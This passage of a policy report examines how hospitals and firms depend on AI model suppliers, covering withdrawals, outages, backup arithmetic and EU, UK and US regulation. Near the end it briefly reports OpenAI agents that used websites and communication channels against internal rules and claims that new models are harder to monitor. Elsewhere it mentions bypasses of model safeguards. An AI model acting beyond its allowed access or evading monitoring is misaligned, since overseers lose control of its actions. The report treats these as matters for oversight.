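| Users of GPT-5 and o3 | OpenAI, under its retirement policy | 183 days | Newer OpenAI models, some of them dearer | The old models, permanently |
| Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, under export law | Hours at most | Older Claude models and competitors' models | Probably small |
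| Federal agencies | The president, as head of the government | – | Other developers' models | Anthropic's federal sales, at least until June |
| Windsurf | Anthropic, as the seller | Less than five days | Claude from other hosts; users' own accounts | Access returned within weeks |
| Cursor | OpenAI, under a change-of-owner clause | 76 days, then an extension | Users' own accounts, with limits; other models | About three months without new OpenAI models |

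If the software firm needed three months to switch to another developer's model, only the notice for GPT-5 and o3 would have been long enough. The 76 days Cursor got would have left the firm about two weeks short. The length of notice also depends on what the customer negotiated. Cursor was large enough to have its own contract with OpenAI, but a small software firm usually has to accept standard terms, which may let the supplier withdraw at will.

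A developer that cuts off one customer usually leaves other ways to get its models. Windsurf could buy Claude from other hosts, and Cursor's users could have brought their own accounts. The Commerce Department's order cut off all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at once, because it applied to the models wherever customers bought them. Using Fable 5 on two platforms would have protected a software firm against a dispute with one of them, but not against the order.

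The law does little to help customers when a supplier withdraws. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that European rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

### When a threat is credible

A supplier can also get better terms by threatening to cut off access. Suppose it wants a contract change that would gain it 20 and lose the customer 20. If the customer refuses, the supplier cuts off access until one of them gives in. Each week of the cutoff, the supplier loses sales worth 2 and the customer loses work worth 10.

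The longest that either side could hold out before losing more than the change is worth is

$$T = \frac{B}{c}$$

where $B$ is what that side has at stake and $c$ is what each week costs it. For the supplier this is ten weeks and for the customer two. If both know the figures, the customer does best to agree before the cut-off begins. Now suppose the customer can send almost all its requests to another model, so that a week costs it only 1. It can then hold out for 20 weeks, and the supplier's threat is a bluff.

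When the stakes are equal, a supplier's threat to withdraw is credible only if withdrawal would hurt the supplier less than the customer. When the stakes differ, the side that cares a great deal about the outcome may hold out even if it loses more each week than the other side does. Anthropic could give up its federal sales because it cared a great deal about its two exceptions. The Pentagon's threat was credible, since the Pentagon carried it out, but Anthropic still didn't sign.

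A supplier sometimes gains by cutting off a customer, even if the customer concedes nothing. Anthropic was short of computing power in 2025, so it could sell the capacity it withdrew from Windsurf to another customer. It also avoided supplying a company that its main competitor planned to buy. A threat to cut off access is generally more credible during a shortage than in a slump, when the supplier needs the sales.

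OpenAI's threat to Cursor is harder to judge because the terms of the new protections haven't been published. If OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's traffic, SpaceX could have held out for a long time. OpenAI could also have afforded to lose Cursor's payments, but it would have given up a place where many programmers choose between models. It let its 12 November deadline pass, which suggests that it preferred a deal. The threat worked if the protections are substantial, but if they are weak, OpenAI backed down and SpaceX will take OpenAI's next deadline less seriously.

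A developer has so much more bargaining power than a firm as small as the hospital's supplier that it doesn't negotiate with the firm and would rarely bother to threaten it. The developer can announce new terms to all its customers, as Anthropic did with the 30-day retention rule on the same two models, and let those who object leave.

### The power to recall

People worried about dependence will see the ability to turn off a model everywhere as a danger, but it is also a safety measure. Developers can't find every fault before release, so someone has to be able to withdraw a model that proves dangerous afterwards.

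Anthropic's own statement supports this. The company suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to bypasses, and expects that people will eventually find general methods that unlock most of what a model's safeguards block. If it is right, a recall may one day be the only adequate response. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but complains that the June order met none of these conditions. It warned that if officials recalled a model over every narrow bypass, no developer could release anything new.

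The June shutdown showed that a recall can work quickly. Anthropic received the order in the late afternoon and disabled both models by the end of the day, on a service that it said reached hundreds of millions of people. It could do this because it and a few hosting platforms controlled every copy that customers used. OpenAI, by comparison, took more than a week to shut down the models behind the attack on Hugging Face.

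A full recall is the least targeted of several options. A developer can close one attacker's account, adjust the classifiers to catch a newly discovered bypass, or limit a model to approved users. None of these disrupts other customers' work. The government restricted access by nationality, which fits badly with the danger it seems to have been worried about, because an American criminal could use the same bypass that a Canadian doctor would have no reason to use.

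Recall also becomes harder to use as a model becomes more useful. Officials could switch off a three-day-old model without worrying much about patients. But if hospitals had relied on it for a year to detect sepsis, switching it off suddenly could kill people within hours, and officials would have to weigh those deaths against a danger they might have seen only in a demonstration. They might reasonably hesitate, and a developer could count on that. The power to recall a model is therefore more valuable if users keep a fallback, such as an older model or nurses who can still check for sepsis themselves.

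Recalling one model achieves little if other models can do the same harm. This was part of Anthropic's complaint about GPT-5.5, and it applies even more to open-weight models. A developer that discovers a serious danger in such a model can delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face and the hosting platforms to delete theirs. That would stop people who rely on a hosted version and slow down newcomers, but it would not remove the copies that users have already downloaded. A user who wanted the model for an attack would have the least reason to delete it. Compute providers could close only the accounts they already knew were running it. The same limits apply to a closed model once someone has stolen its parameters.

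A hospital might choose an open-weight model because no government or developer can take it away. TecAdmin recommends running one on a company's own server to avoid forced retirements. This is sensible for discharge letters, where a faulty model does limited harm and the hospital can replace it. But if a model could help someone break into a hospital's systems, no government or developer can take it away from an attacker either. The developer's only chance to make the right decision about releasing such a model is before it publishes the parameters.

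## How does a failure at one supplier spread, and how much does a second supplier help?

AI services break down far more often than anyone withdraws them. The monitoring service Pulsetic, cited in IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?*, counted over 100 ChatGPT incidents in the three months to mid-November 2026, some of them minor. Some of the longest interruptions began at a supplier that ChatGPT's users had no dealings with.

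| Outage | What went wrong | How long it lasted | AI services affected | Monitoring and control tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 19 to 20 October 2025 | Automatic programs erased a database's internet address | 14.5 hours | ChatGPT, among others | Customers couldn't open support cases, and some couldn't sign in |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | An oversized file crashed software across the network | About 3 hours for most traffic, almost 6 in all | ChatGPT | Most customers couldn't log in to their dashboards |
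| Microsoft's West US region, 23 July 2026 | Maintenance removed network routes | Nearly 5 hours | Almost certainly ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's interface for developers | A Microsoft monitoring tool had problems too |

### A database without an address

Many of Amazon's own cloud services depend on its database service, DynamoDB. Programs find the database through the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that several copies of one program keep those addresses up to date. On 19 October one copy in Northern Virginia ran unusually slowly and overwrote the newest list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that old list. This left the database with no address, and the automatic system couldn't repair the damage.

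Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses in under three. The trouble lasted until the next afternoon because other systems had failed in the meantime. The system that starts new rented machines had lost track of Amazon's physical servers and got stuck trying to re-register them all. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Later, a system that checks machines' health took working ones out of service because their network settings hadn't arrived yet.

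Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them, though the copies were slow to update. But some customers outside Virginia couldn't sign in to Amazon's management console, and one data-analysis service rejected certain log-ins worldwide because it checked them in Virginia. The support centre moved to another region as planned, but then received wrong account data and locked customers out. Akamai, which sells competing cloud services, says customers' written instructions for switching by hand relied on Amazon interfaces that were down.

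### One file, sent everywhere

Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Cloudflare's incident report (2025) traces the November failure to a change in database permissions, which put duplicate entries into a file used to recognise bots. The file grew past a fixed limit and crashed the software that read it. Cloudflare refreshes this file across its whole network every few minutes to keep up with new attacks, so having machines all over the world did not protect it.

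An automated test detected the problem three minutes after customers first saw errors, but Cloudflare's staff needed almost three more hours to stop the bad file from spreading. At first only some versions of the file were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down too, and staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's debugging tools used so much processing power that they slowed the network further.

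ChatGPT was the best-known AI service affected by the outage Lawler describes in *Cloudflare explains Tuesday’s outage that temporarily took down ChatGPT*. OpenAI's models may have been working normally while users were unable to reach them. Customers also had trouble changing their Cloudflare settings, because the log-in page used Cloudflare's own test for telling people from bots.

### A maintenance job in California

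OpenAI had other regions to move to on 23 July 2026, but some of its users still had errors over a period of 6 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) blames an infrastructure provider, whose maintenance system removed network routes and disrupted traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI doesn't name the provider, but the cause matches that of the Microsoft West US failure described in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026). DrDroid's *Azure Front Door/CDN Status* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's notice, which gives the same starting time as OpenAI's report, to the minute.

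OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic to other regions about an hour after the trouble started. Service first recovered two and a half hours later, about ten minutes before the provider finished restoring its network, so the provider's repair probably helped more than the move did. Then the provider's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic switched on in further regions and dropped traffic there, causing a second wave of errors.

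Microsoft's notice lists Application Insights, which customers use to monitor their own software, among the affected services. OpenAI's image-moderation requests, which check pictures for forbidden content, also had errors. OpenAI doesn't say whether it blocked the unchecked pictures or let them through. If the hospital's logging failed while an agent was ordering medicines, the hospital would face a similar choice between stopping the agent and letting it work unrecorded. Stopping is safer if staff can place the orders themselves.

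### Adding up the downtime

The hospital's request passes through several services, and the doctor gets no letter if any of them fails. Suppose there are four, each works 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently. The whole chain then works

$$0.999^4 \approx 0.996$$

or 99.6% of the time. That leaves about 35 hours of downtime a year, although no single service is down for more than nine.

A backup multiplies the failures instead. If the hospital can use either of two independent model suppliers, each up 99.9% of the time, both are down together for

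$$0.001 \times 0.001 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \approx 32$$

seconds a year. But suppose both run in a single cloud region that is up 99.95% of the time. Whenever the region fails, so do both suppliers, which leaves at least

$$0.0005 \times 8{,}760 \approx 4.4$$

hours a year. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup. One supplier alone would be down for 8.8 hours, including the region's 4.4, so the second supplier only halves the downtime.

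Actual AI services can fall well short of 99.9% uptime. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, reports that Claude's developer interface had 98.95% uptime over the 90 days to 8 April 2026, or about 23 hours of downtime.

| Arrangement | Downtime a year |
|---|---|
| One service at 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Four such services in a chain | 35 hours |
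| The same chain, with the model at 98.95% | 118 hours |
| Two independent suppliers at 99.9% | 32 seconds |
| Two independent suppliers at 98.95% | 58 minutes |
| Two suppliers in one region that is up 99.95% | At least 4.4 hours |

Disruptions seem to have become more common. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) counts days on which user complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times their usual level. Four major apps had a total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them Claude's. Claude was growing fast, and more users send more complaints, so the increase overstates how much its reliability fell.

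A yearly total also doesn't show how long each interruption lasts. The hospital could do without its sepsis warnings for perhaps an hour. Each of the three outages in the first table lasted longer than that, but if the 35 hours came as 420 five-minute interruptions spread over the year, none would exceed the limit.

### When the backup fails too

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) uses the official times to show that Claude and ChatGPT had problems simultaneously for 93 minutes. Two independent services with 99.9% uptime would take about 177 years to build up that much shared downtime, but two with 98.95% uptime would take only about a year and a half. The overlap could therefore have been bad luck, especially as neither service failed completely.

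Claude's and Grok's problems are more likely to have had a common cause, since they began four minutes apart. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reported that SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" for an outage in Memphis, and that Anthropic hadn't said whether its own trouble was related. Anthropic rents all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. If that was the link, a customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude was paying two developers but still depending on one data-centre operator.

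OpenAI blamed a routing error. ITPro mentions speculation on X that users switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't support it. Whatever the causes, an organisation could lose both of its main options at once. Duke University's IT office reported disruptions to both Claude and OpenAI's services that same morning (*AI*, 2026).

A second supplier would have been more useful on 23 November, when Claude and ChatGPT had problems at different times. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports errors from 09:50 to 11:08 UTC, and its *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports errors from 15:50 to 16:39. Keeping a smaller Claude model in reserve wouldn't have helped, because Claude's errors affected the whole range, from Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.2.

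Separate regions can also share a fault. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that GPT-5.2 was degraded in seven of its regions for about 20 hours in March. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports that drone strikes in the Gulf that month hit one Amazon region in the United Arab Emirates and took another in Bahrain offline. A hospital that had to keep its data in the Gulf might have chosen those two regions.

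Sometimes one supplier buys from the other. Tauschek describes how a faulty update stopped many Google Cloud services for about three hours in June 2025. Several Cloudflare services also failed, because one of them stored data with an outside supplier that went down in the Google failure. A customer using Google and Cloudflare as alternatives could have learned about this dependence only by asking what Cloudflare relied on.

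### Why switching models is harder than the sum suggests

The 32 seconds assume that the second model takes over immediately and does the job equally well. Suppose it can't take over in one out of every ten failures of the first. The yearly downtime is then

$$0.001 \times 0.1 \times 8{,}760 \approx 0.88$$

hours, or about 53 minutes. That is 100 times as long as before, even though the two suppliers themselves are as reliable as ever.

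The software firm's instructions, tools and safety tests fit only one model, and the hospital approved only that one. If switching models takes three months, as in the earlier example, a contract with a second developer does not help during a three-hour outage unless the firm has prepared for the switch beforehand. The firm then has to repeat the tests whenever either model changes, so keeping a backup ready could nearly double its testing costs.

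Agents make it harder to switch to a second supplier. An agent may fail after ordering a medicine but before recording the order, and a second model that restarts the task could order it again. The firm can prevent this by giving each order a number that lets the pharmacy's system recognise a repeat, and by storing the agent's progress outside the model supplier's systems.

Some firms do switch suppliers. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, moved its AI agent from Claude Opus 4.6 to an OpenAI model because, he told the Journal, "Anthropic has just been going down all the time". He still thought Opus was the best model for businesses, so he seems to have accepted a somewhat worse model to get steadier service.

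A backup also needs spare capacity. Suppose two suppliers are the same size and each has room for 10% more requests than it usually gets. If one fails and all its customers move to the other, the second supplier will have room for only a tenth of their requests. In the CRN article, the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes says suppliers can't add capacity for AI as quickly as they can add ordinary web servers, because the hardware is specialised and scarce.

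In 2026 developers didn't always have enough capacity for their existing customers. In late March Anthropic limited how much users could do on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific Time. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power. Earlier in March, Claude had failed after many users left ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's work for the US military. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that the sudden increase in users may help explain the failure. Those users had moved over several days, whereas an outage at ChatGPT could send many more to Claude within minutes.

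Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about the peak-hour limits, which may not have applied to a software firm that pays for each request. But such a firm could still find its backup supplier full unless it had reserved capacity there, which it would have to pay for even in a year without outages.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest backup for the hospital's software firm is probably the same model on a second cloud, because the firm's instructions and most of its test results would carry over. On 23 November IsAIDownNow listed only Anthropic's own services as affected, so Claude may still have been working on Amazon's and Google's platforms. A second cloud wouldn't help if the model itself had a fault.

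The firm also has to make sure that its traffic actually moves. OpenAI (2026) reports that maintenance at its cloud provider on 19 July knocked out a copy of a database in one region, and the remaining capacity there couldn't carry the load. OpenAI's automatic system redirected too little traffic, so engineers started moving it by hand after 38 minutes. Service was back to normal 19 minutes later. The second region worked well as a backup, but the recovery needed engineers who knew what to do and healthy machines with spare capacity.

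Running a model on several types of chip protects a developer from a shortage or design fault in one of them, but the developer then has more kinds of software to maintain. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. InfoQ (2025) reports that two came from the set-up or software of Google's TPUs. The third misrouted requests, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic said each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause. Claude kept answering throughout, so much of the damage would not have shown up in an uptime figure.

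A small open-weight model on the hospital's own machines would keep working without the developer, the cloud or an internet connection. Hugging Face fell back on such a model in July, when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on it. The hospital would have to buy a machine that stands idle most of the time, test the model and accept that it may write worse letters. This is hardly worth the trouble for discharge letters, but it could be for sepsis warnings if the small model recognises sepsis reliably enough. None of the incident reports above measures how well such a backup works during an outage.

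Manual work shares the fewest suppliers with the AI service, but it takes more staff time. If doctors write 100 letters a day and each takes ten minutes longer by hand, the hospital loses almost 17 hours of their time daily. It can manage that for a few days. Nurses who take over the sepsis checks need to be on the ward already and practised at doing them, so the hospital would have to rehearse the switch and keep enough of these nurses on each shift.

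Monitoring from separate infrastructure is cheaper than any of these. A small program on another cloud could send the model a test request every minute and text the hospital when the answers stop or look wrong. Suppliers' own notices are a poor substitute. When users reported hours of trouble with ChatGPT one Monday in November, OpenAI's status page listed no incident. A monitoring tool from the same cloud can fail along with the service it monitors. *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026), a third-party copy of Microsoft's review, lists Azure Monitor among the services affected when a transformer failed in the company's West US region in February 2026.

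## What does the law require of those others depend on?

A hospital can pay for a backup, but it can't make a company three contracts away report a fault or open its records. Several laws now impose such duties on AI and cloud companies. The European Union has the most of these laws, so the example from here on is a hospital in an EU country. Companies owe most of these duties to a regulator or to their direct customers, so the hospital has few rights of its own.

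### The AI Act's two timetables

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products firms build with them. The developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

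Lawmakers have postponed the stricter rules for products, which cover "high-risk" uses. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who bears it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the model to firms that build on it (Article 53) | Developer | Enforceable now |
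| Reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Developers of the most capable models | Enforceable now |
| Agree in writing what information and help a product's maker will get (Article 25) | Supplier and maker of a high-risk product | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Maker and deployer of a high-risk product, each for the logs it controls | December 2027 or August 2028 |
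| Assess the effect on people's rights (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | December 2027 |

The assistant that writes discharge letters is probably not high-risk, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention such paperwork. A system that warns nurses of sepsis is probably a medical device, so the Act's product rules would apply to it only from August 2028. Medical-device law already requires a manufacturer that corrects a dangerous fault to warn the hospitals using the device. But the manufacturer is the firm that sells the sepsis system, and the developer of the model inside it may have no legal duty to the hospital.

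### Explaining the model

Under Article 53, the developer must give firms that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The required minimum includes the permitted uses, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the kind of data the model learned from. The software firm would learn how to connect its assistant to the model, but not necessarily how often the model omits an allergy. Developers can withhold trade secrets. The Act also exempts developers of open-weight models released under a free licence from this duty, unless the models are among the most capable.

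Article 25 will require makers of high-risk products and their suppliers to agree on the information, technical access and help the supplier provides. A small software firm would then have a legal reason to ask a large developer for more than the standard documents. The developer could avoid the work by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

Reed and colleagues think companies withhold what they know about risks mostly for commercial confidentiality. Documentation rules can partly overcome that, but they don't help when the developer hasn't discovered the fault either. The researchers would leave the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI, and hold its suppliers responsible according to what each knew and could control. Microsoft funded the project, though such a rule would give suppliers like Microsoft more duties.

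A software firm that gets poor documentation can complain. The Commission introduced a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool when enforcement began, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The AI Office would still have to decide whether to pursue the complaint, and the firm might hesitate to annoy a developer that would take three months to replace.

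### Keeping logs

A pharmacist might discover in May that a high-risk system has been leaving out allergies since January. Under the postponed rules, the hospital and the software firm would still have any January logs they controlled, because they would have to keep them for six months. The Act sets no such requirement for the model's developer or the hosting platform. If they deleted prompts after 30 days or kept none, January's prompts would not be available in May.

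For the discharge letters, the hospital must rely on its contract with the software firm even after 2027. It can ask for six months of logs in that contract too, but European data-protection law limits how long either party may keep patients' data without a good reason, so the hospital should write down why it needs the logs.

### Reporting incidents

Reporting deadlines range from hours to weeks, and they start at different points.

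| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| AI Act, Article 73, once the high-risk rules apply | Maker of the product | National authority | 15 days at most, less for deaths |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
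| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | State office | 72 hours |
| UK rules for critical suppliers to finance | Four cloud companies | Financial regulators and the firms that rely on them | Promptly |

These laws also differ in what they count as an incident. The AI Act includes a death or serious harm to a person's health, even if the AI caused it only indirectly. California's categories mostly concern catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control. If an AI-written discharge letter left out an allergy and the patient died, the developer might have to report it under the AI Act but probably not under California's law.

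### Who must tell the hospital?

A second hospital, which buys from a different software firm, might find that the same model left out an allergy and nearly killed a patient. It would probably tell its supplier, which might tell the developer. If the model is one of the most capable, the developer then has to tell the AI Office. None of these parties has to tell the first hospital.

Article 53 requires the developer to keep its documentation current, so it might have to update it. The first hospital's software firm would get the update and could pass it on. When the high-risk rules apply, a firm that finds its product in breach will have to correct it and inform the hospitals it supplies, but no others. The first hospital would benefit if both hospitals bought the same product and that product counted as high-risk.

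Under European law, if someone stole the letters from a company processing them for the hospital, that company would have to tell the hospital without undue delay. The hospital would therefore learn more reliably that correct letters had been stolen than that some letters were wrong.

Requiring developers to alert every user to every fault would also work badly, because a developer with millions of customers would send so many notices that a hospital couldn't pick out the dangerous ones. The AI Office could instead publish short anonymous summaries of the incidents it receives, sorted by type of use. Until then, the hospital can require the software firm by contract to forward any warning from the developer within, say, two days. The firm can also ask its other customers to agree to share their incidents.

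An American hospital would be no better informed, because the reports under the California and New York laws go to state officials.

### Staying available

Banks have better legal protection than hospitals against a supplier's failure. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to finance since January 2025. It requires banks to plan how they would leave an important technology supplier and to have contracts that let them inspect and audit it. European supervisors also oversee the suppliers whose failure would endanger the financial system. They have designated 19 such suppliers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

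DORA's supervisors can inspect these companies, recommend changes, and penalise a company that withholds information. If a company ignores a recommendation, the authorities' last resort is to order banks to stop using the service. Supervisors designate these companies because banks would find them hard to replace, so a cloud company could reasonably doubt that the authorities would give that order.

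The British regime gives regulators more direct power, since they can make rules for the suppliers and enforce them. In July 2026 the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. These businesses must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) adds that they must keep the firms that rely on them informed, particularly during major incidents.

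Neither the British list nor the first European one, from November 2025, includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on both lists as cloud companies, though they also make models. So when a bank uses Claude through Amazon, regulators supervise Amazon but not Anthropic, which develops the model. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee thinks the government may eventually need to designate specific AI firms.

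One reason to wait before designating developers is that few banks may yet depend on one model for anything whose failure would threaten the financial system. But supervisors need time to gather evidence, which is a reason to designate developers soon. The first British designations came 18 months after the rules took effect in January 2025.

The hospital would benefit if a cloud company fixed a weakness in a data centre that banks also use. But the British regulators oversee only services to finance, so a British hospital using the same machines would have no right to the notices a bank gets. In the EU, a cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud and data-centre companies to report significant incidents and, where appropriate, to inform affected customers in any sector. Britain is preparing to extend its cybersecurity law to data centres. The bill had reached its final parliamentary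 stages by early December, according to Macfarlanes' *Portfolio Company Briefing* (2026).

These laws deal with a supplier that breaks down. They don't require a developer to keep selling a model or to give a minimum period of notice before retiring it. The AI Act lets the Commission have a dangerous model withdrawn, but no rule in European law protects those who depend on a safe model from losing it.

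### Letting customers leave

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025. A customer can normally end its contract with no more than two months' notice. The old provider then has 30 days to help with the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. It must keep the service running during the move. From 12 January 2027, it may no longer charge for the switch or the data transfer involved.

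Two months plus 30 days is close to the three months that the software firm might need to adapt its product to another model, but the law doesn't shorten that work. The firm can take its data, but not the model or the safety tests the hospital has accepted, and it has no assurance that the new provider will have spare capacity. The Data Act therefore helps most with moving to the same model on a different cloud, which was already the easiest move.

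The European Commission may soon impose more duties on the two largest clouds under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates companies that act as "gatekeepers" between businesses and their customers. In June 2026, it announced that it provisionally considers Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds gatekeepers, though neither meets the law's usual numerical thresholds. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* lists high switching costs among the Commission's reasons. The Commission also found that a cloud's AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" for buyers.

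Amazon has about 30% of the European market and Microsoft 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026). Amazon says that competition in Europe is healthy and that regulations overlap, while Microsoft objects that regulators are ignoring Google's growing power. Microsoft's objection has merit, but Google's growth doesn't make it easier for existing Microsoft customers to leave.

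The Commission had not made its final decision by 30 November. *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, cites two people who expected the decision within weeks, with new conditions beyond the usual gatekeeper rules, but wouldn't describe those conditions. The companies would have six months to comply, so a decision in December 2026 would change little for customers before June 2027.

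Britain has so far relied on persuasion. A cloud market study by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended formal investigations of Amazon and Microsoft. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) says that in March 2026 the CMA chose to work with the companies on voluntary steps instead. By October the companies had dropped data-transfer fees for customers who leave, reduced them for those who use several clouds, and begun to connect their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's.

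The CMA calls these steps material but wants more, such as log-in systems that work across clouds. It will report again in spring 2027. Voluntary steps can come sooner than a legal order would, and British customers already have some of them. But a company can reverse a voluntary step once the regulator stops paying attention. Microsoft has welcomed an "acknowledgement" that its position in cloud doesn't justify designation, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The CMA's announcement doesn't go that far, and the CMA could still open a formal investigation.

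The CMA may be able to regulate part of the cloud market in another way. It has proposed designating Microsoft's business software, which would let it act on licence terms that make Microsoft programs less attractive on rival clouds. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

The United States has no comparable federal rules. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) calls the American cloud market "unregulated" and offers sample text for a law that would require providers to treat customers neutrally and make their data portable, separate cloud companies from some of their other businesses, and designate the cloud as critical infrastructure. He also proposes identity checks on customers. Separating these businesses would address the conflicts of interest that FTC staff described, but it might also end the investments that paid for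 much of Anthropic's growth.

### Submitting to audit

The AI Office can demand a developer's documents, run its own tests on a model if the information it receives isn't enough and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It began by sending requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

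One set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training material. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers that don't comply.

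The inquiry soon included the year's agent incidents. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German outlet Heise, reported that the Commission was concerned about OpenAI models that had used websites and communication channels against internal rules. A spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself.

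By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three organisations and their supporters called on the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

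The letter also objects that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to verify claims such as how much compute a developer used. Cloud companies' billing records could help where the developer rents its machines. The Commission's slow start is defensible because its powers were less than four months old. But OpenAI's own staff misjudged the alerts they saw in June, so asking OpenAI what happened can't replace testing.

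Illinois legislation goes further than California's or New York's by providing for outside audits of large developers. An audit of a developer's safety procedures could expose poor monitoring, but the auditor would have little reason to look at discharge letters.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break a public promise but no law. Amazon and Microsoft were not among the six.

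Deployers will also have to examine their own use of AI. A public hospital that wants to use AI to sort emergency patients by urgency will first have to assess how this would affect people's rights, and send the results to the authorities. The Commission has drafted a template for the assessment and is taking comments on it until 15 January 2027. Suppliers will have much of the information hospitals need. DORA gives banks the right to inspect important suppliers, but hospitals have to negotiate for that right.

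### Countries with little leverage

The EU can put pressure on American developers because they want to sell to its large market. A small country that banned a model would mostly deprive its own hospitals of it. If the country also has no AI data centres, it can't send inspectors to the machines or order a local operator to switch them off. Even a rich country may learn of an incident late, as Australia did with the Medicare incident.

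Poorer countries often don't check the systems they already use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. The audit count leaves out unpublished audits, including two that the researchers' organisation, Eticas, completed for governments in the region.

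One published audit covers Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which patients are about to get worse. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. The auditors found gaps in data protection and in how the warnings fitted into the staff's decisions. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for the work, which shows that a funder can get access even where no regulator has asked for it. Amnesty International had no such backing when it tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, and the authorities denied it access.

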